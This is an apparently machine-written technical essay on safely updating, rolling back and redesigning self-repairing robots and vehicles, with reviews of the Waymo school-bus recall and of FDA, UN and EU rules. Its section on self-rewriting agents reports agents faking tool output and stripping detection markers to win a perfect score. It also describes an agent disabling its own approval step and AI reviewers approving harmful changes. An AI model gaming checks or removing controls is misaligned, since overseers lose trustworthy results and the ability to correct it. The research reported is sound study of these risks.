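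Qin and colleagues compared testing updates before release with rolling them back afterwards. They created 12 bad updates across four runs by adding random noise to the weights of simulated robot skills. The release test rejected any version whose average reward was more than 10% below that of the version in service. It stopped all 12, which is unsurprising, since each had lost at least 16%. It also rejected 22.5% of the versions that the researchers had not damaged, although some of those may have been worse anyway.

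The rollback program let every update through and restored the old version if performance dropped by more than 15%. It caught 9 of the 12 bad updates and never reacted to a good one. The three it missed were all in one run, where the drops ranged from 6.0 to 13.4%. The robot had already used each of the other nine bad versions before the program reacted. A rollback is therefore a poor substitute for a release test, though it can catch some bad updates that the test misses.

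### Installing the new version

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, treat validation, release and activation as separate steps, so new weights that pass the test do not yet control a robot. A robot can download a new module during a delivery but should activate it only in a safe state, such as standing in its depot with the motors off. The robot should keep the old version in memory and restart from it if the power fails during the change.

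Parts that depend on each other have to change together. Another work titled *Physical AI* (2026) recommends listing the weights, image processing, units of movement, controller settings and supported hardware for each release. If a new module reports distances in centimetres and the old planner reads them as metres, the planner will treat a chain 80 centimetres away as if it were 80 metres away. Each robot also has its own camera calibration, which the installer has to check.

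Next, the robot runs the new version silently alongside the old one. Both receive the same images, but only the old version affects the driving. This step can reveal a module that crashes, responds too slowly or mistakes shadows for chains. When the two versions disagree, the robot can save the images for a person to examine. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) places the silent run after the offline test and before a limited release, because live use includes workloads that a fixed test lacks.

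A silent run suits a perception module better than a path planner because a person can look at an image and judge which version described it correctly. With a planner, the old version keeps choosing the route, so nobody sees what would have happened if the new one had chosen. Prediction error was misleading in ContinualDrive for the same reason. A silent run also cannot reveal the error when both versions miss the chain.

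The operator then releases the new version to a few robots, which software engineers call a canary release, and keeps the old version on the rest of the fleet for comparison. The two groups have to run over the same period, with similar streets, hours and weather. Otherwise, if the new version goes live in the first dry week of spring, a drop in collisions may be due to the weather. Models are often retrained because conditions are changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that conditions are then also changing during the comparison, and that the new version may have learned from corrupted data.

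*Physical AI* warns that an improved average can also hide a problem on one type of robot. If a tenth of the fleet has an older camera, the operator should include some of those robots in the test and report their results separately.

A small release reveals common faults much sooner than rare ones. Twenty robots making 30 deliveries a day complete 4,200 in a week. If nobody is hurt, the 3/n rule shows only that the injury rate is probably below 1 in 1,400 deliveries. A rate near that limit would be far too high for a fleet that makes thousands of deliveries a day. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), an algorithm for releasing new versions to safety-critical robots, uses a trial window of 30 seconds and restores the old version after any software error. That is long enough to catch a program that crashes on start-up, but a robot might not leave its depot in that time.

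### Watching the indicators

Injuries are too rare to guide these decisions, so operators watch safety performance indicators that change sooner. For the delivery robot, these might be bumper contacts, emergency stops, requests for help, and cases where the lidar detects something the camera does not. Each indicator should correspond to a claim in the safety case. For example, if the claim is that the robot detects obstacles across its path, bumper contacts are direct evidence against it.

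A lower alarm level detects more real increases in risk but also produces more false alarms. Suppose the fleet normally has two bumper contacts in 10,000 deliveries. An alarm set at four contacts would go off by chance in about one in seven periods of 10,000 deliveries. An alarm set at six would go off by chance in less than 2% of periods, but if the new module had doubled the true rate, it would still go off in only about 21% of them. Counting contacts over more deliveries makes the choice easier but exposes more people to the new version.

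Some indicators also move in the expected direction for the wrong reason. A repaired module should cause more stops because it detects chains that the old one missed, but it would also cause more stops if it mistook shadows for chains. A fall in stops is even harder to interpret, because a module that misses pedestrians also causes fewer stops. The operator has to check a sample of images both from stops and from drives in which nothing seemed to happen.

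The results should also go into the safety case, because its existing evidence describes the system before the repair. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) presents a method for assessing safety cases repeatedly during development, by checking the argument against cases that others have reviewed and then judging the quality of the evidence.

### When a rollback fails

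If an indicator crosses its limit, the operator stops the release and restores the old version. Restoring it cannot undo an injury, and the old version may no longer suit the conditions. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, every bad update that lowered performance by clearly less than the 15% limit stayed in service. A module that misses one rare kind of obstacle might hardly affect average performance.

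The robot's planner, stored data or settings may also have changed to fit the new version, and a rollback can leave those changes in place. In Robo-COP, for example, the robot records advice for itself while it tries out a candidate, such as to avoid the learned grasping policy because it keeps failing. If the program then restores the old policy, that advice still steers the robot away from it, even though it may work well. Zhang and colleagues have the program mark such advice as unverified after every decision, so the robot can test it again. A delivery robot would also need to mark as unverified any hazard regions that a faulty module had added. The operator should have someone review them, since some may be real.

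A rollback also brings back the original fault, so the hazard region at the car park has to stay in force throughout the release.

Systems differ on whether a person must approve a rollback. *RoboLineage* (2026) manages successive versions of a robot's learned behaviour. Its program recommends whether to deploy, hold or roll back, and which version to return to, but an operator confirms both deployments and rollbacks. *ICAN-Deploy* restores the old version automatically. For the delivery robot, waiting for approval makes little sense if the old version is intact, its operating conditions still hold and the robot can switch to it in a safe place. If any of these is in doubt, the robot should stop at a waiting place and call a person.

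### One mistake in every vehicle

Robots with the same weights have the same weaknesses, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on a given day, so the fleet averages one failure a day. If the failures are independent, the operator soon notices them. If they all depend on one condition that occurs on one day in 1,000, such as low sun on wet paving, the fleet may run for years without trouble and then have 1,000 failures in an afternoon.

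Releasing a repair in stages limits how many robots share a new fault at first, but it cannot reveal a fault that appears only in conditions absent from the trial. Keeping part of the fleet on the old version for longer helps, provided that version does not have the same weakness. The response to an alarm also needs staging, because robots that all stop at once could block pavements and crossings across a city. Before a robot is told to stop, it needs a waiting place it can reach.

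### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus recall involved a fault that an update introduced. According to NHTSA's filing, the company's cars had long had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus might classify itself as in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The avoidance feature could misfire without being changed itself, and a test of the new prediction method alone could have shown an improvement.

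Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to issue a correction outside its normal schedule. It released the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November to all 3,067 vehicles with the defect. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

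The Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November about the update, according to a district memo quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the new software. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had an appropriate fix and whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and the district's transport director said the company disagreed with the request.

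In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations after the test. Such a test can produce useful recordings of lights and stop arms, but it includes far too few independent encounters to rule out a rare failure in traffic.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after the correction reached every car. On 19 December a school-bus camera filmed another Waymo car failing to stop fully while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, as The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported. Waymo told the newspaper that its performance had improved materially since the update. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

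One of these had a different immediate cause. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

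On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when every affected car already had the new software. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. The correction may have removed the fault described in the recall but left other ways for a car to pass a bus. To find those, a release test would have needed to check whether the car stayed stopped until the stop arm folded away, with the remote assistant included in the test.

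## Redesigning the system

If information about a chain is lost in the early layers of the network, retraining may never make the robot detect it reliably. Engineers would then change the design, for example by adding a sensor. "Redesign" covers at least four kinds of work, which differ in how much of the result people have examined beforehand.

| Kind of redesign | Example after the collision | What people have not examined beforehand |
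|---|---|---|
| Switch to a prepared architecture | Turn on a module that combines camera and lidar, which engineers built earlier and left off | Nothing, if engineers analysed each arrangement as a whole |
| Optimise design parameters | Recalculate the camera's angle and the speed limit in car parks | The particular values |
| Rewrite code | Change the line that discards faint obstacles | The new behaviour |
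| Change the requirement or the managing system | Exempt thin obstacles from the rule about stopping, or edit the program that tests repairs | The standard for judging every later repair |

### Switching to a prepared architecture

An architecture is a set of modules and the connections between them. To switch architectures safely, the managing system starts the new modules while the old ones are still driving the robot, checks that data is arriving, stops the robot at a waiting place and hands control to the new ones.

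Engineers can approve every change of architecture in advance only if there are few enough to examine. With four architectures, there are 12 possible switches from one to another, and a team can check each one. But if the managing system can turn ten modules on and off independently, it can produce 1,024 architectures and more than a million switches between them. Testing each module separately does not cover those combinations. The managing system should therefore choose from a short list of complete architectures, each with its own operating conditions. It can then switch between them without human review.

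### Searching for failures and better designs together

In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) look for likely failures and for design changes that prevent them. They divide the numbers that describe a simulated system into design parameters, which engineers choose, and outside conditions, which nobody controls. For the delivery robot, the camera's angle is a design parameter and the height of a chain is an outside condition.

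The method starts with random designs and random conditions, then alternates between two searches:

1. It looks for designs that perform well under all the failure conditions found so far.
2. It takes the best of those designs and looks for conditions that would make it fail.

The second search is necessary because each design change makes the old list of failures out of date.

Dawson and Fan draw conditions with a probability proportional to p × eᴶ, where p is how likely the conditions are and J is the cost of what the system does in them. Without p, the method would search only for the worst possible failure and would mostly find freak events. Suppose a chain at dusk has a cost of 5 and a probability of 1 in 100, while a chain in a night-time hailstorm has a cost of 8 and a probability of 1 in 100,000. The method is about 50 times more likely to draw the chain at dusk. When choosing designs,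 it favours those with a low average cost across the listed failures.

Dawson and Fan tried this on simulated search teams, drone formations, power grids, a jet's ground-collision system and a robot arm. They tested each design under 100,000 random sets of conditions. For the drones and power grids, two older methods appeared to have repaired every failure they predicted, but the random tests revealed many more. The new method's predictions matched the worst results of its own designs. It worked best with a simulator that could calculate how a small change in each number would alter the design's penalty score, where lower is better. Compared with searches that lacked this information, it produced designs with scores as low as a tenth as large and needed as few as half the iterations, though each iteration typically took two to three times as long.

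In a demonstration on a real robot arm, the original program knocked over a bottle it was meant to push aside, and the repaired program pushed it aside without knocking it over. The demonstration does not establish a failure rate.

The method finds only failures that the simulator can produce, and somebody has to supply the probabilities of the outside conditions. It also adjusts only numbers that vary continuously, so it can change a camera's angle but cannot add a second sensor. A robot could apply the results without human review if they stay within a range that engineers have already proved safe. Otherwise the results are candidates for the release test.

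### Rewriting code

An early attempt to repair robot code changed a single number. In *Using Taint Analysis and Reinforcement Learning (TARL) to Repair Autonomous Robot Software*, Lyons and Zahra (2020) simulated a robot that shuttled between two points and sometimes arrived late because of mud. Their program compared how well the robot did at each line of code in the designers' simulation and in the muddy one. The biggest difference was at the line that set the speed to five times the remaining distance. The program tried replacing the five with other numbers and applied the best one only in the conditions where the robot had been slow. This restored the original performance. But the test measured whether the robot arrived accurately and on time, so it might not show whether a faster robot was more likely to skid into someone.

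Leach, Timperley and colleagues, in *START*, repair whole statements in the autopilot of a drone under cyberattack. When a monitor detects an attack, the drone circles or hovers while the repair program works through four steps:

1. It recreates the attack in a simulator, using the mission log.
2. It compares the lines of code that ran during the attack with those that run on a normal mission, to find the likely fault.
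3. It deletes, swaps or replaces statements there, or adds new ones, copying any new code from elsewhere in the same file.
4. It runs each candidate in the simulator and accepts those that pass every test, including the recreated attack.

A separate team planted 14 flaws in the software. The program repaired 11 of them. With the system's other defences also helping, the simulated drone completed its mission in 12 of the 14 scenarios. In the eight scenarios that Leach and colleagues timed, the search took between 35 seconds and 5 minutes, with a median of 72 seconds. The whole process took about ten minutes, which would use roughly two-thirds of a consumer drone's battery.

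Some of the accepted patches were poor. One blocked an attack by stopping the drone from responding to any request to change its settings. Another replaced a faulty division with an unrelated line that made the drone send a status report whenever somebody tried the attack. Both passed because the tests checked only that the drone visited every point on its route and finished in the expected state.

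The drone temporarily installs the first patch that passes while developers review the alternatives. A second program groups patches that behave alike, which cut the number to review by 40 to 45% in the scenarios with the two poor patches. Installing an unreviewed patch makes sense for a drone that may otherwise crash or fall under an attacker's control. A delivery robot at a waiting place risks much less by staying there until somebody has read the patch.

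### Changing the requirement

Sometimes the system is right and the written requirement is out of date. For example, engineers may have fitted a faster engine on purpose while the specification still gives the old engine's limit. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites a requirement to match recorded behaviour. Engineers must first decide, without the program's help, that the requirement is at fault.

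In one example, a requirement limits a simulated car's engine to 4,650 revolutions per minute over a stated range of throttle and brake settings. In a recorded run, the engine reached about 4,765. The requirement would fit the run if its limit were raised to 4,800, or if it were suspended whenever the throttle had been above 96.3% for at least 2.56 seconds.

The program mixes and mutates requirements over ten generations, favouring versions that fit all 100 recorded runs, stay close to the original wording and remain informative. Babikian and colleagues tested it on 12 requirements from six simulated systems. The most productive version of the program generated 972 candidates, of which 267 fitted every run and passed checks for trivial statements and mismatched units. An expert reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each system under two rankings and found between four and ten of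 them useful.

A requirement counted as "useful" if it was not true by definition and did not restrict a quantity to a single value, which is a low standard. One top-ranked candidate replaced a time limit with a limit on braking, so the requirement then covered the engine's speed only during very light braking. An engineer might accept that change to a specification, but it would be a poor repair to a safety rule.

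A managing system should never relax a safety requirement by itself. Suppose the delivery robot is required to stop before any obstacle across its path. The recorded collision with the chain violates that requirement. Changing "any obstacle" to "any obstacle more than 3 centimetres thick" would fit every recording and barely alter the wording, but the robot would hit the chain again. More recordings can't justify such a change, because the program wrote the new requirement to fit them.

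### Agents that rewrite themselves

Coding agents are programs that use a language model to write and run software. An agent's tools and instructions are software too, so it can edit them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents do this repeatedly. The system's name refers to a theoretical machine that changes its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The researchers considered such proofs impossible in practice, so they relied on tests instead.

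The system started with one simple agent and produced 80 new versions in each run. To make each one, it selected an earlier version, which examined the logs of its own test results, proposed an improvement and wrote the code. Improvements included replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and trying a task several times and picking the best attempt. The language model's weights never changed. The best agent solved 50% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20% for the first agent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

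A new version entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it did not outscore its parent. This helped the search, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. An operator could not run a robot fleet this way, since each weak version would be driving among people. The researchers ran the agents on isolated computers with time limits, kept a record of every change, and did not let the agents alter the program that selected and scored them.

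In one experiment, the agents sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool they had never run. To detect this, the researchers put special markers in the records of real tool use and checked whether the markers appeared in the agent's own text. One version still got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes without solving the problem, by removing the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone. The best version that did not cheat scored 1.67, so a release test based on the score would have chosen the version that cheated. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and cheating was more common when they did not.

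Later agents can change more. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets an agent edit the procedure that produces its successors, which is equivalent to a robot rewriting its managing system. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task. This leaves little time for anyone to check the changed tools.

Self-modification is easier to accept when mistakes do little harm. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that runs experiments on recommendation models. When a training job fails for an operational reason, such as a wrong hardware setting, the system records the cause and the fix in a "playbook" that later sessions read. It once diagnosed why its own monitoring programs kept stopping after a few hours and wrote a replacement.

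Over 31 experiments on one model, operational fixes per experiment fell from 4.0 to 1.3. Then the model changed, and five experiments in a row needed fixes, partly because they used the wrong hardware for the new version. The last six experiments averaged 0.5 fixes. The system adds entries to the playbook without any separate check, which the researchers list as a gap. A bad entry mostly wastes computing time, but a robot fleet that had to relearn its repairs after every design change could injure someone each time it failed.

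### Does a redesign need human review?

The argument for review has three premises:

1. A new structure can create hazards that the old analysis never listed.
2. Tests written for the old design may miss those hazards.
3. A system that changes its goals or its own checker removes the basis on which people approved it.

The best reply is that software could review every redesign. Proof tools could check the new system and independent AI reviewers could redo the hazard analysis, perhaps in minutes.

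The first premise is true, but it implies only that somebody or something must redo the analysis. Much of that work follows a procedure. In Leveson's method, analysts ask four questions about every command, so a redesign that adds six commands raises 24 new questions, and an AI reviewer could work through them all. Researchers could test whether it would do this as well as people by planting known hazards in a set of redesigns and counting how many the human and AI reviewers each find.

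Proof tools help less with unlisted hazards, because they prove only what somebody has written down. They work very well when the standard is exact. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), an agent repaired every defect that the tests identified in two compilers (programs that translate code), with no evidence that it had gamed the checks. A correct compiler must preserve the meaning of the program it translates, but nobody has an equally exact definition of safe behaviour on a pavement.

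The two poor drone patches support the second premise, since both passed every test. But a reviewer can write new tests for the new design, and Dawson and Fan's method searches for new failures after each change. These new tests and searches answer the objection for anything the simulator models correctly. If the simulator leaves out radar reflections from wet railings, new simulated tests will miss them too. A redesigned robot therefore needs trials on real streets, no matter who reviews the design.

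*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and then disables the approval step for that tool. Calling all three changes "self-improvement" hides that the first changes the standard for judging the agent's work and the last removes a control.

Adding AI reviewers doesn't solve this if they rely on the same corrupted test. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave self-modifying agents tampered tests that led later versions to write insecure code. One agent's panel of three AI reviewers approved the harmful change as a way to raise the score. Independent reviewers would need their own goals, tests and evidence, all outside the managing system's control.

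If the managing system cannot edit its goals or its checker, the third premise is also no longer an objection to ordinary redesigns. It is still a reason to forbid the system from making those edits at all. People should make them, because they involve deciding how much risk pedestrians should bear, and no proof can settle that.

On current evidence, the argument for review holds for new code and new structures, though good results from street trials and tests with planted hazards could weaken it. It does not justify reviewing every switch to an architecture that people have already analysed, or every adjustment within a proven range.

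### What a second sensor reopens

Suppose the operator decides to add a short-range radar, which may detect a metal chain that the camera misses, and a fusion module that merges the two sensors' reports. A technician has to fit the radar, but the data centre could write the fusion module by itself.

The result depends heavily on how the module merges the reports. Suppose the camera misses 60% of thin chains, the radar misses 10%, and the misses are independent. If the module reports an obstacle when either sensor detects one, it misses 6% of chains. If it requires both to detect one, it misses 64%, which is worse than the camera alone. It would also discard pedestrians that only the camera detected. The old analysis could not have listed that hazard because it did not exist in the old design.

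Reporting an obstacle when either sensor detects one also causes more needless stops than using one sensor alone. If the camera causes a needless stop on 1% of deliveries and the radar on 4%, the robot will stop needlessly on about 5%, sometimes in the middle of a crossing.

The redesign reopens at least these claims in the safety case:

| Claim | Why the engineers must reopen it |
|---|---|
| The robot detects obstacles across its path | The old tests covered the camera's reports, but the path planner now receives the merged ones |
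| The robot places obstacles correctly | A radar mounted 2 degrees off puts an obstacle 5 metres away about 17 centimetres to one side |
| The robot stops in time | If fusion takes an extra 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 15 centimetres before braking |
| The robot does not stop on crossings without good reason | The radar may react to drain covers or railings |
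| The robot goes to a waiting place if a sensor fails | The radar can fail, or send old data, while the camera is still working |
| The emergency stop works even if the main software fails | The new parts may share its power supply, clock or processor |
| The hazard analysis covers the whole system | The system has new components, connections and ways to fail |

Other claims do not need to be re-examined. The brake tests still apply if the radar adds little weight, and so do the limits on the size of hazard regions.

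Software can help draw up the list. Babikian and colleagues point to change-impact analysis, which can use recorded links between a system's design and its safety case to trace the effects of an update. A program using those links would reopen the claim about detecting obstacles. But it would miss the claim about the emergency stop if the radar and the stop shared a power supply and nobody had recorded the connection. An engineer therefore has to check the links against a robot with the radar fitted before relying on the list.

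## What regulators allow without a new approval

Adding the radar would also raise a legal question, because a vehicle's approval covers the version that the authority examined. Regulators handle later changes differently. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan of future changes together with a medical device. In Europe, Japan and many other places, authorities approve a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer must return to them when it changes software that the approval depends on. US federal law requires no approval before a vehicle goes on sale, but the manufacturer must report and fix safety defects afterwards.

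Much vehicle law does not apply to a small pavement robot. The UN's new regulation on automated driving covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and US federal vehicle law covers vehicles made mainly for public roads. In the EU, the robot would probably count as machinery. Under the 2023 Machinery Regulation, a software change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a hazard, or raises a risk, that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. The vehicle rules are still worth studying because they cover driving software in much more detail than the machinery rules do.

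### Approving a plan of changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts what it calls a predetermined change control plan for medical devices that use AI. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the method for developing, validating and installing them;
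- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan when it reviews the device, and the manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without another submission. The manufacturer should also specify whether software or a person will apply each change, and whether the change will be the same on all devices or differ by site. Changes can therefore be automatic or site-specific, but the FDA has to know about them in advance.

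Suppose a program looks for tumours on scans, and its plan allows retraining for new models of scanner. The manufacturer may install a retrained version only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 6% of tumours. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. The plan does not mention children, so the manufacturer needs to make a new submission before using the program on them.

If the plan also lets each hospital's copy adjust itself to local scans, every copy becomes a different program and needs its own test. Small hospitals could rarely produce enough evidence for one. A hospital with 60 confirmed tumours, for example, could meet the 6% limit only if its copy missed none of them, since a single miss would raise the upper bound to nearly 8%.

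Nobody offers such a plan for delivery robots, but an operator could use the same format to list the repairs it wants to automate.

| Part of the plan | Hazard region | Retrained perception module |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Add a region of up to ten metres at the site of a collision | Detect chains, ropes and cables with the existing camera |
| Method | Check routes and waiting places with all regions in force; send images to the operator | Labels checked by people, a sealed test set, simulated driving with the real planner, staged release |
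| Impact | Detours, trapped robots, regions that somebody planted | Missed pedestrians, needless stops on crossings, altered safety margins |

The regulator would approve a procedure for the perception module without seeing the weights, much as designers do for a Type III adaptation. The approval would then depend entirely on the tests and pass marks, and the ContinualDrive experiments showed that prediction error alone is a poor test for a path planner.

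### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

To get type approval, a manufacturer submits documents and a representative vehicle. If they pass, it can sell any number of vehicles of that type. UN Regulation No. 156 covers the software those vehicles receive later. A manufacturer applying for approval needs a certificate showing that it has a sound system for managing updates, according to the copy of the regulation in Glama's *UN R156*. The EU has made the regulation part of its own whole-vehicle approval, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

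An update goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer identifies which vehicles the update is for and which software and hardware they have.
2. It works out whether the update affects anything that an authority approved, or adds or alters a function.
3. If no approval is affected, the manufacturer records its reasoning and installs the update.
4. If an approval is affected, the manufacturer applies to extend it or for a new one. An identification number for the approved software changes too, so that inspectors can tell which version a vehicle has.
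5. If an over-the-air installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

Retraining a car's perception module to detect chains changes how it detects obstacles. An authority will have examined that function, so the manufacturer would normally reach step 4. The UN working party on automated vehicles took that view in 2022. According to *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software that matters to an approval also needs approval.

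A later document on AI in vehicle safety, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, applies the same reasoning to learning in service. Regulated safety systems do not train themselves incrementally on the road. Retraining produces a new version, and the manufacturer must verify, validate and assess it again before releasing it under Regulation 156.

Learning in individual vehicles would be especially hard to fit into the approval system, which is based on vehicles of one type sharing their software. If 1,000 cars each retrained every night, they would produce 365,000 versions a year. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a participant in the UN talks had named learning in individual vehicles as an open question by early 2021. Collecting the data from all the cars and training one new version avoids the problem and leaves the manufacturer with only one version to test.

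The rules on updates are still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party adopted amendments to Regulation 156, which covers software identification and updates, in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a proposal to let manufacturers seek separate approvals for software on registered vehicles and on new ones, for example after a hardware change in production. This would help a company whose older vehicles have a weaker camera and need a different repair.

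The Netherlands suggested a bigger change in a presentation of October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would assess how a manufacturer manages its AI, including data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, and the manufacturer would then not need a new approval for each model update. This is close to the FDA's approach, except that the authority would approve an organisation's general procedures instead of a list of changes to one product. Authorities would need to judge those procedures well, but a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* warned that they had no frame of reference for auditing the development of AI in safety-critical functions.

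### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take two forms because countries belong to two agreements. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. A parallel global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

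Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, parties have six months to object, until 30 January 2027. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the 62 parties object, which would take 13 objections. That looks unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and they agreed unanimously. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the working party's secretary expected the rules to take effect in January.

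The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft global version, explains that manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate and report events that matter to safety, and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. They must also describe the operational domain, including its geographic limits, road types and weather.

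These duties suit a system that changes, since new evidence is easier to add to a safety case than to a single test. But they do not specify when a change needs a new approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the drafters listed system updates as a topic for later work. Their next proposed amendments are due by the end of October 2027 and a final set a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the meantime, Regulation 156 remains the main guide to updates.

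A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 covers safety cases and monitoring after deployment, among other subjects. It cannot fill the gap by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an earlier draft that explained the requirements and gave examples but created no new duties. It also reports that the guidance work covered safety performance indicators.

The European Commission tested two such indicators on a US collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, the distance to whatever was ahead, ranked a crash as more dangerous than normal driving about 88% of the time. The other, the time left before a collision, did so about 83% of the time. If the vehicle calculated these indicators from its own description of the surroundings, neither would warn of the chain, because that description omits it.

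The reporting duties have a similar limit. Manufacturers must report cases where a vehicle needs to reach a stable stop and fails to. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE noted in April 2026 that this duty did not cover a vehicle that stopped successfully in an unsafe place. Manufacturers might therefore not have to report, under this duty, a vehicle that stopped on a level crossing because a hazard region had closed its route. An operator that automates hazard regions should record such stops anyway.

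### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It classes a missed detection as an operational safety issue even when no component has broken, so it would cover the chain if the robot were a car.

Its definitions help show which repairs affect the approval. The driving task includes steering, braking, detecting objects and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing destinations and waypoints. A hazard region that sends a car to another entrance mostly changes the waypoints, so it is easier to defend as ordinary route choice than one that makes the car swerve around a marked patch, which changes how the car plans a manoeuvre. However, manufacturers have to list maps and positioning among the system's major components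 when they apply, so map changes may still fall under the approval. The safest course is to have the authority examine from the start the procedure for adding regions.

Switching to a prepared configuration fits more easily within an existing approval. The rules define a control strategy as the system's way of staying safe in particular conditions, and give a temporary reduction in top speed as an example. If the authority approved the slow car-park profile and the conditions for using it, the vehicle stays within that approval when it selects the profile in those conditions.

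In March 2026 the European Commission added detailed requirements for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows speeds of up to 30 km/h and makes it possible to approve these cars in unlimited numbers. Under an earlier scheme, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. A self-parking car must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. A chain across an entrance is an obstacle, but the basic detection tests use the smallest *road user* that the manufacturer says the car can detect. A car could therefore pass those tests without encountering a chain, unless the authority used its power to demand extra scenarios.

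The manufacturer must also have an operating manual with a process for assessing planned changes to the operational domain. The requirement does not specify whether a person or a program does the assessment. A program could therefore check that a temporary closure leaves every car a way out, provided the manual describes that check and the authority accepts it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a provision much like the FDA's plan. The Act normally requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system, a legal category that includes many safety components of regulated products. For a system that continues to learn after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

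The Act's provision on changes determined in advance does not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves approved vehicles to vehicle law, and only requires the Commission to take its technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing new vehicle rules. The provision is not one of those requirements but part of the rules on conformity assessment, so the Commission has no duty to copy it. One of the technical requirements does deal with learning, and obliges providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs become inputs to its later operation. A perception module that trains on its own label of "open ground" has this kind of feedback loop.

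The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to a headline in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. For cars, the delay matters less than when the Commission next revises the vehicle rules.

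### Recalls in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. They can change driving software without asking NHTSA first, as long as they do not disable equipment that the standards require. States can require their own permits, as California does.

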